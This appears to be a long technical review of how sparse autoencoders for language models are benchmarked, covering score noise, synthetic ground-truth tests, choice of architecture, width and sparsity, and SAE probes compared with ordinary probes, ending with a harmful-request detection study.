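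Chanin also compared the differences between the four SAEs with the jitter from one snapshot to the next, after removing the trend. A ratio of 1 means that the SAEs differ from each other no more than a single SAE varies between snapshots. The ratio was 14.2 for reconstruction error, 5.4 to 6.6 for sae-probes, and 4.2 for sparse probing at k = 1. For TPP, it was 3.0 to 3.9 at N = 50 and 100, but only 1.1 to 1.6 at N = 5, 10 and 500. TPP therefore distinguishes these SAEs best at N = 50 and 100, where training makes its score worse.

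#### Telling similar SAEs apart

These four SAEs were deliberately very different. Most research compares small changes to one design, so Chanin also trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many smaller nested dictionaries each training step used. He trained every version three times, with different seeds, for 300 million tokens. He then split the variance of each score into differences between the four versions, between training seeds, and between snapshots of the same run.

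| Score | Version | Training seed | Snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 39% | 0% | 61% |
| sae-probes, k = 1 | 27% | 8% | 65% |
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 25% | 9% | 66% |
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 5% | 71% | 24% |
| TPP, N = 10 | 10% | 13% | 77% |
| TPP, N = 500 | 5% | 1% | 94% |
| SCR, N = 10 | 9% | 45% | 46% |

In simulations with pure noise, the share of variance attributed to the version exceeded 20% in fewer than one in a thousand trials. Only seven of the 34 actual scores exceeded 20%: three measures of reconstruction, the share of latents that are ever active, sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5, and the overall RAVEL score. For sparse probing at k = 1, most of the variance came from the training seed, so a researcher who trained each version once could easily have mistaken the effect of a lucky seed for an effect of the design.

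A low share doesn't always mean that a score is random. The snapshot column includes steady trends as well as jitter, and TPP at N = 500 has a strong downward trend. Its rankings of the four versions were still very similar across the three training seeds, with an average rank correlation of 0.87. A low share could also mean that the versions are about equally good at representing features, in which case even a perfect test shouldn't separate them. Nobody knows how well these SAEs represent features, so this experiment can't show whether a score is insensitive or the versions are in fact about equal.

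For nine of the 34 scores, including TPP at N = 10, 20 and 100, each training seed produced a different winner. This illustrates how little a single training run can establish, but as Chanin points out, it isn't strong evidence on its own. If every winner were picked at random, about 13 of the 34 scores would have a different winner for each seed.

### Testing the tests on known features

To find out whether a high score means that an SAE has found the right features, one has to know what those features are. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a large synthetic dataset for this purpose. Its standard version has 16,384 feature directions in 768 dimensions. Each activation is

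$$a=\sum_i c_i\,d_i+b$$

where d_i is a feature's direction, c_i is its strength (zero if the feature is inactive) and b is a constant offset. An average of 34 features are active at a time.

The dataset imitates several properties that real features probably have. A few features are common, most are rare, and some tend to occur together. About two thirds belong to hierarchies, where a specific feature such as "dog" can be active only if its parent, such as "animal", is also active. Features with the same parent are never active together. Because there are so many directions in 768 dimensions, each feature also overlaps slightly with others. On average, a feature's largest cosine similarity with another is about 0.15.

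Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend testing SAEs with only 4,096 latents, because they assume that real SAEs also have fewer latents than the model has features. The main measure of success pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs to maximise the total similarity, and takes the average:

$$\mathrm{MCC}=\frac{1}{\min(L,N_f)}\sum_{(i,j)}\lvert w_j\cdot d_i\rvert$$

Here w_j is latent j's direction, L is the number of latents and N_f is the number of true features. A perfect dictionary scores 1. MCC doesn't depend on when the latents are active, so shuffling the directions among the latents wouldn't change it. A second measure, F1, takes this into account by treating each latent as a detector for the true feature that its direction matches best.

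For the audit, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on this dataset, with five architectures at seven levels of L0, and wrote synthetic versions of sparse probing, TPP and SCR. A sparse probing task might be to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, or whether two particular features are active together. For TPP, the four classes are four features with the same parent. For SCR, one feature stands in for profession and another for gender. He then calculated the rank correlation between each test's scores and MCC. A value of +1 means the test ranks the SAEs in the same order as MCC, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

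| Test | Smallest setting | Middle setting | Largest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature (k = 1, 4, 16) | +0.70 | +0.76 | +0.49 |
| Sparse probing, combinations (k = 1, 4, 16) | +0.48 | +0.68 | +0.87 |
| TPP (N = 10, 100, 500) | −0.03 | +0.46 | +0.60 |
| SCR (N = 10, 100, 500) | +0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Sparse probing does reasonably well throughout. Its main weakness is that its scores saturate near the maximum. At k = 16, nearly every trained SAE detected single features with over 99% accuracy, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

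TPP at N = 10 has no visible correlation with MCC. With 35 SAEs, the margin of error on the correlation is roughly ±0.3, so a weak positive correlation is possible, but one as strong as sparse probing's is unlikely. SCR tracks MCC well at N = 10, but at N = 500 better dictionaries tend to score lower. Even at N = 10, Chanin found that a perfect dictionary, made from the true directions and activations, scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

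No setting of TPP passes both this check and the training experiment. At N = 10, TPP rises with training but doesn't track the truth. At N = 500, it tracks the truth moderately well but falls with training. SCR at N = 10 tracks the truth, but it fell during training for both BatchTopK SAEs.

#### How far the synthetic results carry over

The synthetic tests may use values of N that are unfair to TPP and SCR. Each synthetic TPP class corresponds to exactly one true feature, so the test needs to delete only one latent from an ideal SAE, and N = 10 deletes nine more. A real concept such as "dentist" presumably involves many features, including teeth, clinics and dental schools. N = 500 deletes 12% of the latents in a dictionary of 4,096, but less than 1% in one of 65k. Unnecessary deletions do the most damage to a perfect dictionary, because each of its latents represents a real feature. This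 could explain both the perfect dictionary's poor result on SCR and the negative correlations at large N.

Differences in sparsity could also distort the correlations. At N = 10, TPP's correlation with F1 is −0.69, so SAEs whose latents were active at the right times tended to have lower TPP scores. But F1 falls as L0 rises for four of the five architectures, and Karvonen and colleagues found that TPP tends to rise with L0. Pooling SAEs with different L0s could produce a negative correlation even if TPP ranked SAEs correctly at any given L0. Since researchers are meant to compare SAEs at matching L0s, correlations at a fixed L0 would be a fairer test of TPP.

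Chanin repeated the tests on three variants of the dataset, in which features were active more often, less often, or with more variable strength. TPP at N = 10 did much better on these, with correlations of +0.65 to +0.77. However, each variant had only nine SAEs, and four of those were controls: the perfect dictionary, two random ones and one with shuffled directions. A test that placed the perfect dictionary first and the two random ones last, then ordered the other six by chance, would average about +0.70. The results therefore show that TPP can recognise extreme cases, but they provide very little evidence about whether it can rank trained SAEs.

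The same caution applies to a result that counts against SCR. Among the trained SAEs, SCR's correlation with MCC at N = 10 ranged from +0.90 on one variant to −0.10 on another. Chanin presents this as a serious failure, but with only five trained SAEs per variant, a correlation can vary that much by chance.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so the synthetic dataset can't be given realistic values for either. They also assume that every feature is a single direction, which may be false for some concepts.

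### The conflict with the 2024 results

In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, Karvonen and colleagues presented rising scores during training as a sanity check that TPP passed. Chanin found that TPP fails a similar check at N = 50 and above, though the two experiments differ in almost every setting.

| | Karvonen and colleagues (2024) | Chanin (2026) |
|---|---|---|
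| SAEs | Six TopK, six standard ReLU | Two BatchTopK, two Matryoshka |
| Layer of Gemma-2-2B | 19 | 12 |
| Latents | About 18,000 | 32,768 |
| Training tokens | 200 million | 1.5 billion |
| Part of training examined | All of it, including the untrained SAE | From 100 million tokens onwards |
| N | Up to 50 | 2 to 500 |
| Choice of latents | Filtered by a language model in the main results | No filter |
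| Formula | Largest changes in accuracy | Average changes in accuracy |

The most important difference is probably that the two experiments cover different parts of training. In 2024, the TopK SAEs reached 80% of their final TPP score within 20 million tokens, long before Chanin's trend lines start. The experiments overlap only between 100 and 200 million tokens. At the rates in Chanin's table, TPP at N = 50 would fall by 0.002 to 0.005 over that range, far less than the reseed noise. Both findings could therefore be correct, with TPP rising quickly at first and then slowly declining.

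This can't be the full explanation, because Chanin saw the same split between small and large N in the SAEs he trained on only 300 million tokens. The architecture, the layer or the formula may also matter. The language-model filter may matter too, since it discards latents unrelated to the concept, which are the most likely to cause needless damage at large N.

Most of this could be settled without training new SAEs, because Karvonen and colleagues have released checkpoints from throughout the training of TopK and ReLU SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Running TPP on these checkpoints at N = 10, 50 and 500, with several seeds and with and without the filter, would show whether the decline depends on the architecture or on the filter.

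### Should researchers stop using TPP and SCR?

The case against ranking SAEs by one run of TPP at small N is strong, because the noise on the two Gemma SAEs is too large compared with the scores. This argument needs no assumptions about synthetic data. The evidence against large N comes from training runs at one layer of one language model, with one seed per SAE, but the results are consistent across all four SAEs and in the set with three seeds. The claim that TPP doesn't track true features is the least certain. It depends on one family of synthetic data, which Chanin helped to design, and on a choice of N that may not suit that data. The audit also has a single author, and it would be worth having another group repeat it.

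At N = 10, SCR has moderate noise, and its scores correlated positively with the ground truth in the main synthetic test. The correlation was still positive at N = 20, the setting that Karvonen and colleagues emphasise, but had turned negative by N = 50. The main reason to distrust SCR at small N is that its scores declined during training.

However, if both tests were dropped, RAVEL would be the only one of the four remaining tests that depends on the latents' directions, and Chanin could run it only on Gemma-2-2B. Studying removal still requires a test like TPP, and a better version seems achievable. Chanin attributes the reliability of sae-probes to its 113 datasets and cross-validated probes, whereas TPP uses two datasets and fixed probe settings. If the noise were independent across datasets, using 32 datasets instead of two would reduce the noise in the average score to a quarter.

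Researchers still report both scores. In *ReSAE*, dated ten days after the audit, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) train each SAE only on the part of a layer's activation that an earlier layer doesn't predict. They compare these SAEs with ordinary ones using sparse probing, TPP and SCR. On Pythia-1.4B with an L0 of 40, sparse probing accuracy at k = 5 was 0.879 for their SAEs and 0.849 for ordinary ones. If the noise is similar to that on Gemma-2-2B, this gap of 0.030 is well above the single-run threshold of 0.012, although the threshold doesn't cover chance variation in training. They also report better TPP scores at most levels of sparsity, but given the audit's results, those improvements need repeated runs before they are strong evidence.

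### A reporting checklist

1. Give the number of evaluation seeds and the number of training seeds separately. Evaluation seeds are enough for a claim about two particular SAEs. A claim about an architecture or a training method also needs several training runs, preferably more than three.
2. Report the mean and standard deviation for each SAE, and calculate the threshold from those runs. Use 2.3 s for three runs of each SAE and 1.5 s for five.
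3. Choose k or N before looking at the results, then publish the scores for the other values too. At a 95% threshold, about one comparison in twenty between equally good SAEs will look like a real difference.
4. Match the L0 of the SAEs, or show the scores over the same range of L0.
5. Evaluate several snapshots from late in training. If a score falls while reconstruction improves, don't use it to rank the SAEs.
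6. For TPP, report the target probe's drop and the other probes' average drop separately.
7. Include the score of a random dictionary. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* (2026) does this for every measure of how well SAEs from different seeds agree, and found cases where reconstruction seemed to have converged but the similarity of the directions was within 1.5% of the random baseline.
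8. Don't count pairs of training seeds as independent evidence. Five SAEs form ten pairs, but each SAE appears in four of them, so one unusual SAE affects 40% of the comparisons.

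## Choosing between dictionaries by their scores

Most published comparisons evaluate each SAE once, so a difference between two scores has to be fairly large to be distinguished from chance. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the thresholds for single-run comparisons are 0.035 for sparse probing at k = 1, 0.004 for sae-probes at k = 1, and 0.039 to 0.083 for TPP, depending on N. By this standard, some of the best-known findings about SAEs look reliable, and others could be due to chance.

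### Architecture

Karvonen and colleagues compared seven architectures at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, mostly with 65k latents. At L0s between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight metrics: sparse probing, SCR, TPP, RAVEL and feature absorption. Above an L0 of 200, they were often no longer the best. Better reconstruction can't explain their results, because they ranked fifth on it at L0s below 100, where the order from best to worst was BatchTopK, TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-Annealing and ReLU. (A Gated SAE decides separately whether a latent is active and how strongly, and P-Annealing gradually changes the sparsity penalty during training.)

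The lead on SCR is probably larger than the noise. Karvonen and colleagues put the margin at 30 to 40%. The 65k Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.174 at N = 10, and 30 to 40% of that is 0.05 to 0.07, which is above the threshold of 0.031.

TPP scores are harder to judge because Karvonen and colleagues publish most of them as charts. The April 2025 results file for a Matryoshka SAE with 32,768 latents gives a TPP of 0.108 at N = 20. Chanin's averages for the Gemma Scope SAEs at the same N are 0.069 with 16k latents and 0.045 with 65k. The Matryoshka SAE therefore leads by 0.039 and 0.063, compared with a single-run threshold of 0.063. The SAEs also differ in width, so these leads are weak support for Matryoshka at best.

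Sparse probing scores barely differ between architectures, widths or levels of sparsity, so Matryoshka's lead could easily be noise. At k = 1, the 65k Gemma Scope SAE scores 0.72 and raw residual-stream coordinates score 0.65, so the threshold of 0.035 is about half the gap between them. Matryoshka did lead over a range of L0s, which makes noise less likely because each L0 required a separately trained SAE.

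Someone who chose a dictionary only by its sparse probing score with one latent (k = 1) could end up with one that is poor at nearly everything else. The best score at k = 1 came from ReLU SAEs with 65k latents and an L0 above 200, but ReLU SAEs had the worst reconstruction, and every other architecture beat them on SCR, TPP, RAVEL and absorption. The high score may be noise, or it may arise because a one-latent probe doesn't penalise latents for being active on a lot of text. The second explanation may also apply to PCA components, which compare better with SAEs at k = 1 than at k = 5.

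### Width

Wider Gemma Scope dictionaries reconstruct better but isolate concepts less well, and the same holds for most of the SAEBench architectures. As Karvonen and colleagues increased the width from 4k to 65k latents, the latents became easier for language models to describe, but SCR and absorption scores got worse. Matryoshka SAEs were the main exception, as their SCR scores generally improved and their absorption scores got only slightly worse.

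Karvonen and colleagues suspect that feature splitting is the cause. If a wide dictionary has many narrow latents for one concept, deleting 20 of them leaves much of the concept in place. A Matryoshka SAE should have less of this problem, because its smallest nested dictionary must reconstruct the activation on its own and has room only for broad latents.

Another possible explanation is that 20 latents are a smaller share of a wide dictionary. To check this, Karvonen and colleagues compared the SCR of SAEs with 16k and 65k latents at every N from 5 to 500. They report that architectures without nesting still did worse at the larger width. But according to their chart's caption, ReLU SAEs improved with width, as Matryoshka SAEs did, so the pattern has at least one more exception. They also deleted the same number of latents from both dictionaries, so they never compared equal shares, and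 they checked only SCR.

Chanin's scores allow a rough version of the missing comparison for TPP. The 16k Gemma Scope SAE scored 0.069 after 20 deletions per class. The same share of the 65k SAE would be 80 deletions, and that SAE had already reached 0.094 after 50. The wider dictionary therefore does better at equal shares but worse at equal N. The gap at equal N clearly exceeds the noise only for larger N, not at N = 10 or N = 20. At N = 50 it is 0.044, and the threshold for two averages of five runs is about 0.03 if both SAEs are equally noisy.

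This doesn't rule out splitting. If every concept had split into four latents, removing a concept from a dictionary four times as wide would take four times as many deletions, which is the same share of its latents. The two explanations make nearly the same prediction for TPP. In practice, 80 latents are too many if a person has to read them all, but an automatic procedure could delete 80 as easily as 20.

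#### When more deletions don't help

As dictionaries grow, latents can combine features as well as split into narrower ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) gives the example of a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square would activate two of them. A larger SAE could have nine latents, one for each combination, and a blue square would activate only one. Training favours the larger dictionary because it is sparser.

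Suppose we now want to remove "blue". In the small dictionary, deleting one latent removes it and leaves the shapes intact. In the large one, we have to delete the latents for blue squares, blue circles and blue triangles, so no value of N removes "blue" without also removing the shape of every blue object.

The example is more like SCR, where each text has both a gender and a profession, than TPP, where the classes exclude one another. Colors also exclude one another, so deleting all three blue latents needn't harm a probe for red. Combined latents could therefore explain why extra deletions didn't fix the wide dictionaries' poor scores on SCR but seem to on TPP. This is speculative, since the two comparisons used different SAEs and methods.

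There is some evidence that latents in real SAEs combine several features. Leask and colleagues took the 49,152 directions of an SAE for GPT-2 small and trained a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, to reconstruct them. The second SAE reconstructed the latent for Albert Einstein as a sum of directions for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with E. It used about four such directions per original latent on average, and explained only 55% of the variance in the original directions.

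#### TPP by dictionary size on GPT-2 small

The same paper has a fairly clean test of width. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, on the same 300 million tokens. Their L0s were all between 35 and 44, so differences in sparsity should matter little. Reconstruction error fell with each increase in width, from 2.72 to 1.14.

TPP, with up to 50 latents ablated, generally fell as the dictionaries grew, but not at every step. With only one SAE at each width, the steps where it rose could be chance. As printed, the paper's TPP formula has its terms in the wrong order, like the one in the SAEBench appendix, so a lower score would mean better isolation. If this is a slip, as seems likely, the decline agrees with the results on Gemma. One-latent sparse probing had no general relationship with width, and the best width depended on the dataset.

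A small dictionary can lack a concept altogether, so these results are not necessarily a reason to prefer one. When Leask and colleagues compared the two smallest SAEs, 657 of the 1,536 latents in the larger one had no close match in the smaller one. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". On text where such latents were active, the smaller SAE's reconstructions were considerably worse. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually improved its reconstructions, whereas adding latents that did have a close match usually made them worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice.

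Leask and colleagues conclude that no width gives a complete list of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several widths for each task. TPP couldn't identify a single right width anyway, because it covers only ten classes, and a dictionary that is too small for "make sure" could be ideal for "dentist".

### Sparsity

No single L0 is best on every metric either. Karvonen and colleagues found that a low L0 often makes latents easier for people to interpret. A high L0 improves reconstruction and scores on RAVEL and TPP, and it reduces absorption. Sparse probing and SCR scores are sometimes highest at an intermediate L0.

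Surprisingly, TPP and RAVEL scores were better at L0 values above 400, well outside the usual range of 20 to 200, and the effect was strongest for TPP. Karvonen and colleagues hypothesise that when an SAE can use only a few latents per token, it has to pack several concepts into each one, as in the example of the blue square, so that deleting a latent removes several concepts at once.

Another possible explanation is that having many latents active at once raises an SAE's TPP score. This is probably the only reason the untrained SAE in the 2024 experiments did well on TPP, and a trained SAE with an L0 of 400 or more could benefit from the same effect to a lesser degree. Neither explanation easily accounts for SCR, which uses the same kind of deletion but doesn't tend to give higher scores to SAEs with a high L0.

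Testing a random dictionary at a high L0 would help to show why TPP favors high L0s. Chanin's random dictionary scored close to zero on TPP at an L0 of about 125. If another one scored well at an L0 of 500, the reason would have little to do with concepts. Until someone runs that test, a high TPP score at a high L0 is not a good reason to choose an L0 outside the usual range.

### Three designs from 2026

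#### ReSAE

Poduval and colleagues train each SAE only on what an earlier layer doesn't predict, because an SAE at layer 10 would otherwise spend many of its latents on information that was already there at layer 6. Their prediction is a linear map plus a constant, which leaves the remainder

$$r = h_{\text{later}} - (A\,h_{\text{earlier}} + c)$$

Adding the prediction back reconstructs the full activation. The Gemma-2-9B SAEs were trained at seven layers from 2 to 26, with 65,536 latents and an L0 of 160. The thresholds below come from Gemma-2-2B, so they are only a guide.

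| Test | Ordinary SAEs | ReSAEs | Difference | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, k = 1 | 0.786 | 0.840 | +0.054 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.865 | 0.901 | +0.036 | 0.012 |
| TPP, N latents in total | 0.121 | 0.118 | −0.003 | 0.039 or more |
| TPP, N latents in each layer | 0.220 | 0.252 | +0.032 | 0.039 or more |

The gains on sparse probing are larger than the noise from rerunning the test, although another training run could still change them. Neither TPP difference is larger than that noise, so Poduval and colleagues go too far in calling the second one, a gap of 0.032, clearly better.

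On Pythia-1.4B, the ordinary SAEs had higher SCR scores than the ReSAEs in all eight comparisons. Most of the gaps were modest, but the largest (−0.013 for the ordinary SAE against −0.124 for the ReSAE) was bigger than any of the SCR thresholds. ReSAEs therefore seem to make concepts easier to read but not easier to remove, and may make an unwanted cue harder to remove.

#### Shaped SAEs

The sparse probing gains of ReSAEs were measured on the SAEBench tasks, and *Shaped SAEs* gives a reason to be careful with those tasks. Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues tested two ideas on Gemma-2-2B. The first was to project each activation onto the 1,536 directions, out of 2,304, with the largest average effect on the model's final layer. The second was the matched-filter SAE, a new kind of SAE that applies a learned linear transformation to the activation and then uses the same direction to detect a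 latent and to reconstruct it.

On the SAEBench tasks, at L0s of both 40 and 80, their 16k SAEs beat the TopK SAEs from SAEBench at layer 12 and the Gemma Scope SAEs at layers 12 and 20. On the 113 datasets of sae-probes, the same SAEs were only marginally better. A Matryoshka SAE with 32k latents and an L0 of 40 did about as well on the 113 datasets as their SAE of the same size and L0 at layer 12, and better at layer 20.

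The SAEBench results alone suggest that the new design is the best available, but the sae-probes results suggest that it is roughly level with existing SAEs, and behind Matryoshka in one case. Low sensitivity in sae-probes is unlikely to explain the difference, because its threshold at k = 1 is about a ninth of SAEBench's.

The difference between the suites also appears without any SAE. When Delafrooz Noroozi and colleagues probed individual coordinates, projecting the activations beforehand helped at both layers on SAEBench. On the 113 datasets, it made no clear difference at layer 12 and helped slightly at layer 20. So at least part of the disagreement must come from the tasks or from how each suite prepares its inputs. The SAEBench tasks draw on so few datasets that an improvement suited to topics and professions can raise many scores at once. Running the 113 datasets with SAEBench's mean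 pooling would show how much of the gap is due to pooling.

#### BeFOND

Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*, have the best-controlled comparison of the three. (Chanin is a co-author.) An ordinary encoder calculates all its latents in one step. Their model, BeFOND, has no encoder. It starts with a guess about which latents are active and revises it ten times. Leaving out constant terms and a pull towards each latent's usual frequency, and assuming unit noise, the evidence for latent i is

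$$d_i\cdot x-\sum_{j\neq i}(d_i\cdot d_j)\,r_j$$

where d_i is the latent's direction and r_j is the current estimate of the probability that latent j is active. The sum subtracts whatever the other latents already account for. If the lawn is wet, it may have rained or the sprinkler may have been on. A wet roof makes rain more likely, and the sprinkler then becomes less likely even though the lawn is as wet as before.

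The other change, natural-gradient learning, is meant to help with rare features. In ordinary training, a feature active on one token in 10,000 gets on average a hundredth as much correction for the same error as a feature active on one token in 100. Natural-gradient learning rescales the corrections to compensate. This should matter most in wide dictionaries, where many of the additional latents represent rare features.

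Vafaii and colleagues trained BeFOND with three seeds, and BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with five, at widths from 16k to 524k. On sae-probes at k = 1 and the largest width, BeFOND scored 0.789 and Matryoshka 0.774, each with a standard deviation of 0.002. The gap is only 1.5 percentage points, but it is about four times as large as noise would explain, and the noise here includes differences between training runs. At k = 5 the differences were smaller, and the ranking by AUC and F1 changed with width.

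BeFOND's one-latent accuracy rose by 0.018 from the smallest width to the largest, while the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs gained about 0.006 each. All of these were trained on only 50 million tokens, which is very little for 524k latents. More training might not have helped the ordinary SAEs much, though, since the Gemma Scope SAE of that width was trained on 8 billion tokens and scored 0.7735, almost the same as the Matryoshka SAE.

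On RAVEL, BeFOND scored 0.827 at 524k latents and BatchTopK scored 0.748. RAVEL changes latents inside the running model, so these scores are better evidence of the latents' usefulness for interventions than the probing result is. The main drawback is the compute needed to repeat the calculation ten times for every token. The results also come from one layer of one model, so they need to be repeated on other layers and models.

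### Picking a dictionary for a known concept

Architecture matters less than the literature suggests for someone who already knows which concept they want. A Matryoshka SAE is a sensible default on Gemma-2-2B, especially at large widths, but its advantage on SCR didn't appear on Pythia-160M. If a model has only TopK or JumpReLU SAEs, their sparse probing scores give little reason to train a new one.

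The right width depends on the concept. For a broad concept, such as French or legal language, 16k latents are a good place to start, because a wider dictionary is more likely to have split the concept across several latents. For a rare or specific concept, such as one phrase or one chemical element, a small dictionary may have no latent for it, so it makes sense to include dictionaries with 65k latents or more. An L0 between 50 and 150 is reasonable in both cases.

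Benchmark scores aren't a useful way to choose between close variants of one design. Chanin compared how different metrics ranked the same SAEs. The average rank correlation between metrics was 0.44 for four very different SAEs but 0.08 for four similar Matryoshka SAEs, so the winner among the similar ones depended almost entirely on the metric.

Benchmark averages are most useful to someone who has no particular concept in mind, or no labelled text. With a few hundred labelled examples of a concept, it is better to test the candidate SAEs on it directly. For example, two architectures, two widths and three L0s give twelve candidates. At the speeds Karvonen and colleagues report, running all 35 sparse probing tasks on twelve 16k SAEs would take about 50 minutes, and testing a single concept should take far less.

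The fewer the test texts, the larger the difference between dictionaries must be for such a test to detect it. At an accuracy of 80%, two SAEs tested on separate sets of 1,000 texts must differ by about 3.5 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. With 200 texts each, they must differ by about 8 points. Testing both SAEs on the same texts usually lowers these thresholds somewhat, because some texts are hard for every dictionary.

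If the goal is to remove the concept, the researcher should also run an ablation test on each candidate dictionary, because one that scores well on sparse probing may score badly on removal. Whatever the goal, the final score should come from texts that weren't used to choose the dictionary, since the best of the twelve will have ranked first partly by luck.

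## Deciding between sparse features and an ordinary probe

Someone who only wants to detect a concept can skip the sparse autoencoder (SAE) and train an ordinary probe on the whole activation vector. The SAE is worth the extra work if its latents make the detector more accurate, or if they help the researcher understand what the detector relies on.

Kantamneni and colleagues designed their study of 113 datasets to test the first possibility. They expected SAE probes to do worse than ordinary probes when labelled data was plentiful, because an SAE discards some of the information in an activation. They hoped SAE probes would do better when data was scarce or unreliable. A sparse probe has little capacity to fit accidental patterns, which an ordinary probe can easily do when it has only 20 training texts.

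### The quiver of arrows

The main experiments use last-token activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Kantamneni and colleagues trained five kinds of baseline probe on these activations, with ten settings for each:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights
- logistic regression on up to 100 principal components
- nearest neighbours, which labels a text according to the most similar training texts
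- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees
- a small neural network with one to three hidden layers

The SAE probes work as in sae-probes, with k = 16 or k = 128. Kantamneni and colleagues used each k with dictionaries of 16k, 131k and 1M latents, which gives six SAE probes for each task.

As with the twelve candidate dictionaries, the best of many SAE probes ranks first partly by luck. If 30 probes are equally good and chance moves each one's test AUC by about 0.01, the one that scores highest will have a test AUC about 0.02 above its true value.

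To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues use a method they call the quiver of arrows, in which each probing method is an arrow. For each task, they pick the arrow with the highest AUC on validation data and record its AUC on separate test data. They do this once with only the baselines (B) and once with the SAE probes (S) added. The benefit of having SAEs is

$$\Delta=\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(p^{*}_{B\cup S})-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{test}}(p^{*}_{B})$$

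where p* is the probe with the highest validation AUC in each set. Here is an example with invented numbers.

| Probe | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| SAE probe, k = 16 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| SAE probe, k = 128 | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Without SAE probes, the procedure picks logistic regression, which scores 0.92. With them, it picks the SAE probe with k = 128, which scores 0.91, so Δ is −0.01. Someone who chose by test score would have picked the other SAE probe and reported a gain of 0.01.

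When the procedure picks a baseline both times, Δ is exactly zero, so the average can be close to zero even if the effects are larger on the few tasks where it picks an SAE probe. With six SAE probes to choose from, the procedure is also more likely to pick one that did well on the validation data by luck. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, and the SAE probes still did worse.

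Two other choices could have slightly biased the comparison. Kantamneni and colleagues used test scores when deciding which SAEs and values of k to study, which favours the SAEs. They also chose the layer where the baselines did best. A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the study, objects that a concept might occupy a few latents at some other layer. In that case, a baseline at layer 20 could still combine many weak signals, but a sparse probe could not. The commenter suggests adding every method at several layers to the quiver, which would settle the question.

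### Results in five conditions

| Condition | What changed | Method of comparison | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Up to 1,024 balanced training examples | Quiver | Chosen for 14 of 113 tasks, with a slight fall in average AUC |
| Scarce data | 20 training-set sizes, from 2 to 1,024 | Quiver | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 19 proportions of positive examples, from 5% to 95% | Quiver | No average improvement |
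| Label noise | 11 levels, from no flipped training labels to half | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Worse on average |
| Shifted test data | Eight tasks with altered test texts | One SAE probe against logistic regression | Often worse |

The standard result is unsurprising, but SAEs seemed most likely to help when data was scarce. With very small training sets, the procedure usually picked an SAE probe because several methods had perfect validation scores and Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAEs.

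The last two conditions needed a different comparison, because validation data can't be used to choose the best probe if its labels are wrong or its texts differ from the test texts. For label noise, Kantamneni and colleagues used an SAE with 16k latents and k = 128. The SAE probe still beat logistic regression on many datasets, but performed poorly as the noise increased.

For the shifted tests, Kantamneni and colleagues translated some texts into another language, altered the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and used harder versions of two language-understanding tasks. For example, in the "living room" task from earlier, the latent for mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on the original English test but only 0.64 when the texts were translated into French. They then checked translations of the phrase into 15 languages. The latent was most active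 on the English version and not active at all on the French one.

Removing the less relevant latents, as described earlier, could recover only a small part of this loss, because the most relevant latent represented an English phrase rather than a kind of room. On the French texts, the best of the probe's eight latents was the one described as responding to laboratory materials, with an AUC of 0.65. Either that description is poor or the French test contains some accidental cue.

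The results on Llama-3.1-8B were similar in the first four conditions, although a few datasets favoured SAEs more clearly than any had on Gemma. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't repeat the shifted tests on Llama. They also compared eight SAE architectures on Gemma-2-2B. Newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

In the version published at ICML, Kantamneni and colleagues conclude that SAE probes sometimes outperform the baselines on individual datasets, but that adding them to the baselines does not consistently improve performance. They were more optimistic at first, and the two lead authors, who sign their posts as Subhash and Josh, titled an earlier write-up "SAE Probing: What is it good for? Absolutely something!" In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they describe how promising results for SAEs repeatedly disappeared once they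 found a strong baseline.

### Detecting harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more in-depth test on shifted data. They tried to detect harmful intent in requests to the chat version of Gemma-2-9B, a task with practical use. They counted a request as harmful whether or not the model would have refused it.

The training data combined harmful requests from the HarmBench dataset with harmless ones from the Alpaca dataset. To make the task harder, Smith and colleagues added jailbreaks, which are texts designed to get a model to comply with a harmful request. They also created harmless prompts that contained harmful text, for example by asking only how many words the text had. The shifted test used different datasets, jailbreaks and harmless instructions, such as repeating the text in capitals.

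The ordinary probe had an AUC of 1.0 on familiar data and 0.999 on the shifted test. Sparse probes with one latent couldn't fit the training data well. Those with five or more latents were close to perfect on familiar data but distinctly worse on the shifted test. Smith and colleagues suspected that the SAEs had been trained on too little real chat, so they trained them further on conversations. This closed only about half the gap to the ordinary probe.

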